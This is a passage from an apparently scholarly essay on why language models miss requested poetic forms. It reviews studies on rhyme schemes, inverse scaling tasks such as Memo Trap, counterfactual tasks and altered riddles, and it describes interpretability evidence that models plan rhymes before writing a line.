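A model could also write the wrong form because it doesn't know the right one. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024) tested this knowledge by asking models to choose the form of each of more than 4,100 poems from a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on fixed forms, including uncommon ones such as the sestina, which repeats six end words in a set order, and the pantoum, which repeats whole lines. They did worse on forms that depend on subject or appearance, such as elegies.

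For comparison, 15 literature scholars tried four of the poems. About two-thirds of them identified the sonnet and about half the ballad, while most missed the pantoum and an unusually long haiku. Most of the models identified those last two correctly. Memorization may have helped the models, since GPT-4 could continue 41% of the poems from their titles, authors and first lines. But the models did about as well on poems from printed books with little or no presence online.

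GPT-4 had a good deal of information about poetic forms. When it identified a limerick by Edward Lear, for example, it correctly gave the rhyme scheme as AABBA and described the longer and shorter lines. So when GPT-4 responds to a request for a limerick with five quatrains, the cause is probably not a lack of information about limericks.

Recognizing a poem's form is weaker evidence that a model can work out how the poem sounds. Fourteen lines are usually enough to identify a sonnet, and repeated words are enough for a sestina or pantoum, so a model can name all three without working out any rhyme or stress. Glaser tested stress directly by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to mark the meter of Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, with another sonnet as a worked example. Claude labeled two of the 14 lines as trochaic throughout, though both are iambic in the reference scansion. Both lines open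 on a stressed word, which seems to have misled it. An iambic habit would have favored iambic labels, so this looks like real difficulty with stress.

Belouadi and Eger found what looks like another real difficulty, this time in ChatGPT's rhyming. They asked it for quatrains in AABB, ABAB, ABBA and ABCB and compared the results with ByGPT5's. An automatic scorer rated ChatGPT's rhymes higher only 15% of the time. The comparison favored ByGPT5, since Belouadi and Eger had built it for the task and labeled its training data with the classifiers used for scoring. But when they read ChatGPT's poems, they found it tended to put rhymes in arbitrary positions, even when the prompt included examples of the scheme.

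ChatGPT could find rhymes but had trouble placing them. If habit were the only problem, the examples should have helped, and its mistakes should have followed one scheme. Belouadi and Eger call the study small and don't say how often each wrong scheme appeared, so "arbitrary" is an impression rather than a count.

Some apparent inability is only a lack of training. Popescu-Belis, Atrio and colleagues (2023), in *GPoeT*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on about three million lines of poetry. When they divided its output into pairs of lines, only 11% of the pairs rhymed, counting near rhymes that share only a vowel. They then used a program to rewrite line endings and make 20,000 AABB quatrains. Training the model on those raised the share of rhyming pairs to 59%. Training on couplets written by humans never raised it above 20%, probably because there were fewer of them and their vocabulary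 was more varied.

The 11% understates what the model could do at first, because a perfect ABAB quatrain has no neighboring lines that rhyme and would have scored zero. Still, the jump to 59% shows that a very small model can learn to rhyme from text alone.

The same training did worse on ABAB quatrains. It reached 45%, and only about half of the output came in complete quatrains that the researchers could score. Popescu-Belis and colleagues attribute the difference to distance, because rhymes in ABAB are two lines apart instead of one. If they are right, the outer rhyme of ABBA should be even harder, since its lines are three apart. Each model learned a single scheme and didn't have to follow an instruction, so the experiment tests ability but not how a model chooses between schemes.

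Ability also depends on the language. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that language models working alone produced valid rhymes in Modern Greek less than 4% of the time, compared with 73.1% when a program checked the sounds.

### Sorting the errors in an ABBA quatrain

Habit and inability should produce different mistakes, and a quatrain is short enough to list every possible rhyme scheme. There are 15. All four lines can rhyme (AAAA), or three can (AAAB, AABA, ABAA and ABBB). There can be two rhyming pairs (AABB, ABAB and ABBA), one pair (AABC, ABAC, ABCA, ABBC, ABCB and ABCC) or no rhyme at all (ABCD).

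A model that aims for ABBA but misses a rhyme writes ABCA if it misses the inner rhyme, ABBC if it misses the outer one, and ABCD if it misses both. Missed rhymes alone don't produce ABAB, which needs two new rhymes in the wrong places. A model that falls back on habit writes ABAB or AABB, with both pairs of lines rhyming.

Suppose a researcher asks four imaginary models for 100 ABBA quatrains each:

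- The first always aims for ABBA but finds each rhyme only 70% of the time. It gets both rhymes in 49 poems (0.7 × 0.7), just one of them in 42 and neither in 9.
- The second never misses a rhyme but writes its default form in half the poems, usually ABAB and sometimes AABB.
- The third never misses a rhyme either, but loses track of the order in 75 poems and arranges the two pairs at random. A third of those 75 come out as ABBA by luck.
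- The fourth has a habit and a poor ear. It aims for ABAB in 25 poems and ABBA in the rest, and finds each rhyme 80% of the time.

| Scheme written | Misses rhymes | Falls back on default | Loses the order | Habit and missed rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA (correct) | 49 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| ABCA | 21 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| ABBC | 21 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| ABCD | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ABAB | 0 | 40 | 25 | 16 |
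| AABB | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| ABAC or ABCB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All four models get about half the poems right, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, but their errors help. The first and second models make completely different kinds of errors, and the fourth makes both kinds.

The second and third models are harder to tell apart, because both write ABAB with perfect rhymes. The researcher can separate them by also asking for 100 ABAB quatrains and comparing how often each model switches schemes in each direction. A model that arranges pairs at random will turn ABAB into ABBA as often as it turned ABBA into ABAB, 25 times each. A model with an ABAB habit will turn ABBA into ABAB 40 times but almost never do the reverse.

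This test works only if the researcher knows the model's default rhyme scheme, because a model with a couplet habit would answer both requests in AABB. Asking for some quatrains without specifying a scheme would show the default.

AABB is also an ambiguous mistake. It could come from a habit of writing couplets or from the difficulty with distance that Popescu-Belis and colleagues describe, since couplets rhyme adjacent lines. ABAB is a better sign of habit when the request was for ABBA. Difficulty with distance can't explain it, because the model rhymed line 3 with line 1 when it should have used line 2, which is closer.

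Accidental rhymes between words a model uses often are unlikely to turn ABBA into ABAB, because that takes two of them in one stanza. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, it would happen on average once in 400 quatrains.

Errors in the rhyme checker are a bigger problem. Popescu-Belis and colleagues compared their checker with human annotations of older poems, and it identified 79% of the true rhymes as perfect rhymes. If it missed rhymes independently, it would label only about 62 of 100 flawless ABBA quatrains as ABBA (0.79 × 0.79). It would label most of the others ABCA or ABBC, which are the errors that suggest inability. Many of its misses involved old words and pronunciations, so it should do better on modern vocabulary. An automatic count could still make a model look worse at rhyming than it is.

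Even a clear asymmetry could come from either a strong habit or a weak instruction. The researcher can check by rewording the request, for instance by replacing "ABBA" with "rhyme the first line with the fourth and the second with the third". If the poems then follow the scheme, the problem was the letter notation.

### Which published results pass

The clearest example of habit is Heuser's finding that models often rhyme when the prompt calls for unrhymed verse. The reverse mistake, failing to rhyme when asked to, must be much rarer, since the models nearly always rhymed even when the prompt didn't mention rhyme.

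Llama 2's line counts also come close to passing the test. The larger model got 79% of seven-line requests wrong, compared with 11% of eight-line requests. The asymmetry is large if most of the failed seven-line poems had eight lines, but some may have had six.

The evidence on particular rhyme schemes meets only half the test. Missed rhymes don't explain Dimmendaal's ABAB poem or the ABAB ballads that Li and colleagues saw. But neither study reports how often models asked for ABAB wrote another scheme instead, so the models may have confused the schemes.

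The pattern of a model's errors can help tell habit from inability. Popescu-Belis and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a quatrain whose first line rhymed with the third and whose second rhymed with the fourth. It wrote three quatrains, which they label AAAB, CCDE and FFAA. Lines 1 and 2 rhyme in all three, though the schemes otherwise look random, like the arbitrary rhymes that Belouadi and Eger noticed. A model that aimed for ABAB and missed would rhyme those two lines only by accident, so the pattern fits the couplet habit that Davis encountered. But ChatGPT had also misdescribed ABAB as a scheme in which each line rhymes with the next, so it may have been confused about the scheme as well, and three quatrains are too few to settle the question.

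### Why meter needs a different test

The asymmetry test doesn't work well for meter. English puts weak words such as "the" and "in" before nouns, so a line often begins on a weak syllable by default. A model with no control over stress would therefore tend to write iambs when asked for trochees, but would rarely write trochees when asked for iambs. Its errors would be mostly in one direction even if it had no metrical habit.

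The regularity of the lines is a better guide. Glaser reproduces the verse scholar Marina Tarlinskaja's counts of how often stress falls on the even syllables of a ten-syllable line, where iambic pentameter calls for it. This section omits the tenth syllable because it is usually stressed even in prose.

| | Stress on syllables 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
|---|---|
| Ten-syllable stretches of prose | 38% to 48% |
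| Robert Frost | 61% to 79% |
| Alexander Pope | 74% to 98% |

Ordinary English is far from regular iambic pentameter. So if a model asked for trochees writes lines about as iambic as prose, it is probably failing to control the stress. If the lines are as regular as Pope's, it is writing a meter it learned from verse. GPT-4o's blank verse, with so few runs of weak syllables, fits the second case. The share of GPT poems that Walsh, Preus and Gronski classed as mostly iambic is less useful here, because that label covers both strict and loose iambs.

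A model that writes regular iambs may still be able to write trochees. One way to find out is to ask for the same meter twice, once by name and once through a familiar example. If Claude writes trochaic tetrameter when the prompt mentions *Hiawatha* but iambs when the prompt asks for "trochaic tetrameter", then it can produce the rhythm, at least by imitation, and naming the meter failed to elicit it. If both prompts produce iambs, inability remains a possible explanation. Glaser's remark about Claude and *Hiawatha* suggests that the *Hiawatha* prompt may work, but Glaser doesn't report comparing the two prompts.

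Scoring the syllable count separately from the stresses also helps tell habit from inability. *Chandomitra* (2025), a study of Sanskrit verse generation, similarly separates verses of the wrong length from verses that have the required 32 syllables but break the metrical pattern. An English version could distinguish a model that gets the syllable count wrong from one that always gets it right but puts the stresses in the usual iambic places. The second kind of error would be much stronger evidence of habit.

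## Memorized phrases and familiar tasks against explicit instructions

When a model writes a poem in the wrong form, the cause may be habit, poor control of sound or a slip partway through. Simpler tasks make the cause easier to identify. If a model is told to end a famous quotation with a new word but prefers the original, poor control of sound can't be the reason, because the task involves no rhyming or syllable counting. Researchers have run such tests on models of very different sizes, so the results bear on whether habits weaken or strengthen as models grow.

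### The Memo Trap

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. One winner, Memo Trap, has 936 items, such as a request to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

The evaluators compared the probabilities the model gave to two endings, "heavy" and "fonder", without having it write anything. They marked the item correct if "heavy" had the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. This method shows which of the two endings is more probable, but the model might write neither. A model that gave "heavy" a 2% chance and "fonder" 1% would pass, though it would nearly always write something else.

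McKenzie and colleagues tested several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Meta's OPT, and unreleased models from Anthropic. In most series, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at the largest size, but in both series the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored below it. Because so many series behaved alike, the researchers doubt that the effect depends on a particular training dataset.

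A model that had memorized none of the quotations and did not follow the instruction would score about 50% by chance, so a model that scores 31% must have memorized many of them and favor the familiar endings. The smallest models did better partly because they had memorized fewer quotations.

McKenzie and colleagues later received results for two versions of GPT-4, with few details about either. One had gone through preference training, and the other presumably had not. Both scored below chance, and the second scored lower than every GPT-3 model. Preference training alone was evidently not enough to make GPT-4 usually choose the requested word.

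A model could also prefer "fonder" because it is planning a longer ending that would satisfy the request, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a period to each option to mark the end of the sentence. The example they print already has the periods, so the problem may affect only some items. To explain the falling curves, larger models would have to plan such endings more often than smaller ones, which is possible because a longer ending takes more skill.

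In Resisting Correction, another winning task, a model must copy sentences exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to favor the corrected word. The trend was stronger in two series of models that had been trained further on human ratings. McKenzie and colleagues find this surprising because such training is meant to help models follow instructions. However, the researchers did not put the prompts in the chat format meant for Anthropic's tuned models, which may have affected those models' scores.

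### Accuracy that falls and then rises

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the contest's tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell as model size increased and then rose again, which the researchers call U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on the remaining task rose throughout.

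Memo Trap was one of the six. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on it and on Pattern Match Suppression, a task in which a model must break a repeating pattern.

| Task and prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, no example | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one random example | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Memo Trap, one fixed example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
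| Memo Trap, fixed example with reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Pattern Match Suppression, no example | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pattern Match Suppression, one random example | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression, one fixed example | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Pattern Match Suppression, fixed example with reasoning | 1.8% | 87.1% | 42.0% | 52.2% |

The rise on Memo Trap from 31.0% to 40.2% is too large to be noise in a test with over 900 items. But "U-shaped" overstates the recovery, since the largest model still scored below chance and well below the smallest model. The smallest model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the first drop may reflect training data as much as size.

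Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which for Memo Trap is repeating the quotation word for word. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the easier one, and large ones can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. They call this speculative and did not test it.

Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the instruction gives a similar explanation without assuming that a model ever switches tasks. The invented numbers below reproduce PaLM's curve if its accuracy is taken as the chance that it picks the requested ending on a typical item.

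| Parameters | Odds of the familiar ending before the instruction | Strength of the instruction | Chance of the requested ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 to 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 8 billion | 4 to 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 62 billion | 9 to 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 540 billion | 12 to 1 | 8 | 40% |

Both the habit and the response to the instruction grow at every step. Accuracy falls while the habit grows faster, then recovers once the response to the instruction grows faster. Many other numbers would fit equally well, but the example shows that accuracy can fall even as larger models respond more strongly to instructions.

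Adding one random Memo Trap item with its correct answer to the prompt raised accuracy by about one point in the smallest PaLM model and 18 points in the largest. Wei and colleagues report that a random example also turned the four remaining cases of inverse scaling into flat or U-shaped curves. The result depends on the example, though. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 0.2% with a fixed example. Adding written reasoning to that example raised its accuracy to 52.2%. The reasoning condition required models to write out an answer, so 50% is no longer the chance level there.

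Pattern Match Suppression is closer to verse than Memo Trap because its instruction conflicts with a general pattern. A typical prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", then gives A, B, A, B, A. The right answer is another A, but nearly every large model chose B. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, though people understood it. The only larger models that ever answered correctly were the two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series with further training on highly rated responses. To give the wrong answer, a model only has to continue the pattern already in the prompt, as it might after an earlier stanza in the wrong rhyme scheme.

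### Familiar skills under changed rules

A memorized quotation is a very specific habit. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) examined broader ones by testing GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 counterfactual tasks, each of which keeps a familiar skill but changes one of its usual conventions.

In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in different bases. Ordinary arithmetic uses base 10, where 25 + 36 = 61. In base 9, each column holds nine instead of ten before it carries, so 25 + 36 = 62. To make sure the models understood the change, Wu and colleagues also gave them a simpler question in each base, such as which number comes next. GPT-4 produced these results:

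| Base | Answers directly | Reasons first | Reasons first, with 16 worked examples | Gives the next number correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 usually identified the base the prompt specified but often added incorrectly in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, so familiarity mattered more than closeness to base 10. Worked examples helped a lot, but their benefit was leveling off by the sixteenth example, and a gap of over ten points remained in three bases.

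The gap between bases was wider on longer problems. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering but had no examples, its base-16 accuracy fell from 74.0% on two-digit sums to 9.1% on four-digit sums, while its base-10 accuracy fell only moderately, to 83.4%.

A chess experiment shows even more clearly that a model can understand a rule but fail to apply it. Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether short openings were legal. GPT-4 always gave the new starting positions correctly, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 73.8% under normal rules to 50.0%, no better than guessing.

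A drawing task comes closest to showing a return to the default. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws objects upside down. For objects with a usual way up, such as houses, human raters accepted 89.5% of the normal drawings but only 44.9% of the upside-down ones. For objects without a usual way up, the rate fell only from 72.1% to 68.6%. The raters checked orientation only for the first group, so the extra failures there were probably objects drawn the wrong way up. The published examples include a house and a penguin that GPT-4 failed to turn upside down.

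Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too, the opposite of what happened on Memo Trap. In one exception, Wu and colleagues asked models for the positions of objects from compass directions, then rotated the compass by 180 degrees. When the models reasoned first, GPT-4 fell from 98% to 9%, while PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. Different training data might explain this, but the researchers also point to inverse scaling, in which a stronger model relies more on what it has learned.

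Changed rules can be harder as well as less familiar. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and someone transposing a melody may first recall it in its usual key. Similarly, ABBA may be harder than ABAB as well as less familiar, because its first line has to rhyme with its fourth, while rhyming lines in ABAB are only two lines apart.

### Unlikely answers

A task can be common and still have an unlikely answer. *Embers of Autoregression* tested the effects of task frequency and answer probability separately, partly with ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers. A shift of two is no more complex, but it is about 60 times rarer on the internet, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much worse at decoding it.

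The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and varied how likely the hidden message was as text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences but 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. When reversing the order of a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of the words correctly in a separate test, so not knowing how to spell them doesn't explain these errors.

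The errors often replace something rare with something common. In one decoded message, GPT-4 changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". It also correctly counted a list of 30 letters but answered "30" for a list of 29, and 30 appears much more often in text than 29. Llama 2 tends to write poems of the wrong length when asked for seven lines but not when asked for eight, possibly for a similar reason.

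*Embers of Autoregression* explains the influence of probability with another form of Bayes' rule:

P(answer given input) ∝ P(input given answer) × P(answer)

If the model were certain which answer fit the input, the first term on the right would be zero for every other answer, and the model's habits would have no effect. But its estimates are imperfect. Suppose a wrong answer seems only 5% as compatible with the input as the right one but is 40 times as common. The wrong answer then wins by 2 to 1 (0.05 × 40 = 2). If the model estimated the compatibility more accurately, at 1%, the right answer would win by 2.5 to 1, even though the habit would be just as strong.

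Reasoning models should therefore make fewer of these errors if their extra steps help them read the input more accurately. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

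The difference returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also still did worse when the correct answer was unlikely. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

McCoy and colleagues also found that o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the rare kind of acronym, even though it got almost all of them right. Counting tokens could similarly show whether ABBA is harder than ABAB for a reasoning model, even if it writes both correctly.

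### Newer models

There seem to be no published Memo Trap scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is in Italian. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the openings of 100 proverbs and asked them to choose the exact ending. Every ending offered was wrong, so the right answer was always "None of the other answers". In their English illustration, the options for "Actions speak" include "prouder than swords" and "at higher volume compared to speech".

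OpenAI's o3 did best, at 86%, and Google's small Gemma 3 did worst, at 4%. When Mensa and colleagues added the real ending to the options, o3 reached 98% and Gemma 3 reached 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46% without its reasoning mode and 73% with it. Most models erred mainly by choosing the option that meant the same as the real ending. Two reasoning models often recalled the real ending but did not account for its absence from the options.

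Even capable models can therefore let a familiar phrase override the word "exactly". But failures on this test are easier to explain away than failures on Memo Trap. A model might take the request to mean the closest match, despite the wording, and it never has to write a new ending.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

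None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode. On average, they solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people who tried the same riddles solved 50.5% of the real ones and 80.5% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

Fascendini and colleagues measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the strength of a habit to the errors expected from it on individual items, which none of the verse studies does. The link is still a correlation, and the prompts never told the models that the riddles had changed.

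Among newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Differences in training can evidently matter a great deal, even between leading models.

Larger models can also do worse for reasons unrelated to memorized text. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models beat much larger ones on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. Hakim attributes the larger models' failures to long-winded answers, and asking for brief ones raised their accuracy on those problems by 26 percentage points. So if larger models did worse at verse, that alone would not prove that a common form had overpowered the instruction.

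### How far the comparison with verse holds

Memo Trap tests one memorized string against one required word, and a single choice decides the result. Failures in an ABBA stanza are usually harder to see, because a third line that rhymes with the first would be correct in ABAB. The earlier words in a line may also have already ruled out the right rhyme, and comparing the probabilities of two rhyme words at the end of the line would not reveal that.

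The default form is also a pattern that many different words can fill. A model with an ABAB habit may split its probability among "white", "light", "bright" and many other rhymes for "night", so that no single word is likely. A verse version of Memo Trap would therefore have to add up the probabilities of all the words in each rhyme family. The habit could grow stronger without the model memorizing any particular poem.

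Uncommon forms, however, appear more often in the training text than altered quotations do. Tennyson wrote a long and famous poem in ABBA, for example, while hardly anyone has written that absence makes the heart grow heavy. A larger model should learn more about both ABBA and ABAB. In this respect ABBA resembles base 8, where one worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. An invented scheme may be more like base 9, where one example raised accuracy only from 38.6% to 48.1%. Examples won't help every model, though, since ChatGPT put rhymes in arbitrary places even when Belouadi and Eger showed it the scheme.

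A poem also has to follow its rule repeatedly. A model that favored the right ending by 60 to 40 on every item would score 100% on Memo Trap. If it had the same odds of choosing ABBA over ABAB in each of ten independent stanzas, it would get all ten right only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). GPT-4's trouble with longer sums in unusual bases suggests that length can hurt performance more on an unfamiliar task than on a familiar one.

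Inverse scaling would also look different in verse. Memo Trap offers two options per question, so a model that guesses at random gets about half the questions right, and larger models can score lower than that. A small model asked to write ABBA may fail to rhyme at all and score close to zero, which leaves accuracy little room to fall. Suppose that out of 100 requests for ABBA, a small model writes 5 poems in ABBA and 5 in ABAB, a medium one 20 and 60, and a large one 60 and 30. Accuracy rises with model size, but the number of ABAB poems rises and then falls. Reporting only accuracy would hide the medium model's stronger habit of writing ABAB.

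With these differences in mind, each kind of evidence suggests something different about uncommon forms:

| Evidence | What it predicts for verse as models grow |
|---|---|
| Memo Trap, most model series | More poems land on the default form |
| Memo Trap, PaLM | The pull toward the default grows and then weakens, and an example stanza helps larger models more |
| Counterfactual tasks | Common and uncommon forms both improve, but a gap remains, especially for the rarest forms and for long poems |
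| Tests of o1 | Reasoning models handle uncommon forms almost as well as common ones until the request gets harder |
| Altered riddles | Without extended reasoning, even recent models fall back on the default when a request closely resembles a familiar one |

In *POEMetric*, some weaker models used ABAB when asked for ABCB ballads. This may be similar to what happens with the altered riddles, with the word "ballad" as the familiar cue.

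The main evidence on size in *POEMetric* is that larger models in a family generally followed verse instructions better. This agrees best with the results on counterfactual tasks and counts against a steady decline like the one on Memo Trap, at least in overall accuracy. But *POEMetric* doesn't report how often each wrong scheme appeared at each size, so the pull toward the default could still have grown while the models' rhyming and general skill improved even faster.

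## Evidence that a rhyme is prepared before the line is written

Researchers examine a model's internal state before it starts a line to find out when it chooses the rhyme, because scores for finished poems don't show this.

Most of this research uses rhyming couplets, in which the first line determines the sound that should end the second. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In improvisation, the model writes the second line token by token and chooses a rhyme, such as "rabbit" or "habit", only when it reaches the last word. In planning, it chooses "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads up to it.

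*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, an internal state that is present before a word is due causes the model to produce that word or rhyme later. In backward planning, the model chooses the words in between so that they lead naturally to the planned word. One of the paper's test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it should be "accountant". If an internal state representing "accountant" causes the model to write both words, the model has planned.

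Their counterexample begins "The capital of Texas". At "Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation probably had no part in choosing it. This would be forward planning without backward planning. In verse, such a model could have the right rhyme ready and still write a line that the rhyme doesn't fit.

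### Reading and changing a model's internal state

The models in these studies process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token so far. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers, and each list has 5,376 numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and others, called MLPs, transform the numbers at each token separately.

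A line break is usually a token, sometimes joined to the punctuation before it. It is a natural place to look for a plan because it is the last token the model processes before writing the next line. It also has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme in its activations must have come from elsewhere in the text.

Probes, which Liao and Shi used to test models' knowledge of sound, can also be used to look for a rhyme prepared in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) recorded models' activations at the line break in 1,000 couplets and the rhyme word that each model wrote about eight tokens later. They trained probes to predict the word from the activations and tested them on 200 other couplets.

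A successful probe does not by itself show planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though this requires no planning. Similarly, if the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", anyone who hears it can guess that the second might end in "night". An attention head may copy information about "fright" to the line break, and a probe could predict "night" from that information even if the model never used the copy.

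To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to change it and see whether the writing changes. In activation patching, they replace the state with one from another run. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran a model on the "fear" version, saved its activations at one layer and one token, and inserted them at the same place in the "fright" version. In one case, patching at the last word of the first line produced a second line ending in "appear". As a check, they inserted activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. This almost never produced the other rhyme, so the effect depends on what the inserted state contains, not just on the disturbance.

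Steering is a gentler change than replacing the activations. Researchers add a list of numbers to them, which pushes the model's state in a chosen direction.

The direction can come from a feature, a pattern of activity that represents something such as a word or a topic. A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. A transcoder imitates one of the model's MLPs in a form that is easier to read. It converts the MLP's input h into a much longer list of features, z = f(Wh + b), where W and b are learned in training and f is a fixed function. Nearly every entry in z is zero, and the transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output from z. Because few features are active at once, each tends to represent a single idea. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, then test the label by suppressing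 or strengthening the feature in the original model.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining at the end of the line to favor "rabbit".

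The researchers first built a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. They then worked backward from "rabbit" to find the features that contributed to it. At the end of the first line, the sound of "it" activated features for rhymes such as "eet", "it" and "et". These rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features there later helped the model produce the word.

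The transcoder only approximates the original model, so this chain was a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit", such as one that called the hunger "a powerful habit".

They also tested where the intervention worked. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", found in a different poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

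The plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted a group of comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote "was a" instead of "was like a", which suits "habit" better. This is backward planning, since the model had chosen "like" partly because "rabbit" was coming.

To test whether the effect held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Neither word would otherwise be a likely ending for most of these poems, so the rate can't be due to chance.

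The injected words changed the rest of the line as well as its ending. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote about a "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the planned word overrode the rhyme. Similarly, a model that prepared the wrong rhyme for an ABBA stanza might write a fluent line leading to it, despite being instructed to follow that scheme.

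One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed some of these features or that the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate shows that a word represented at the line break can control the line, but we can't use it to choose between these explanations, because an injection can work whether or not the model had a plan of its own. The figure of about half is closer to an estimate of how often the model represents a planned word there without an injection, though a better transcoder might raise it.

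Suppressing "rabbit" is stronger evidence of natural planning than injecting "green". Ma and Rui note that a model might respond to an inserted state that it doesn't normally use. But if removing a state that was already there changes the line, the model was using it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't document how strongly they steered, and strong enough steering might force a word into the text. Steering at other tokens had no effect, which partly answers this concern. Still, the detailed evidence comes from a few examples in one proprietary model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

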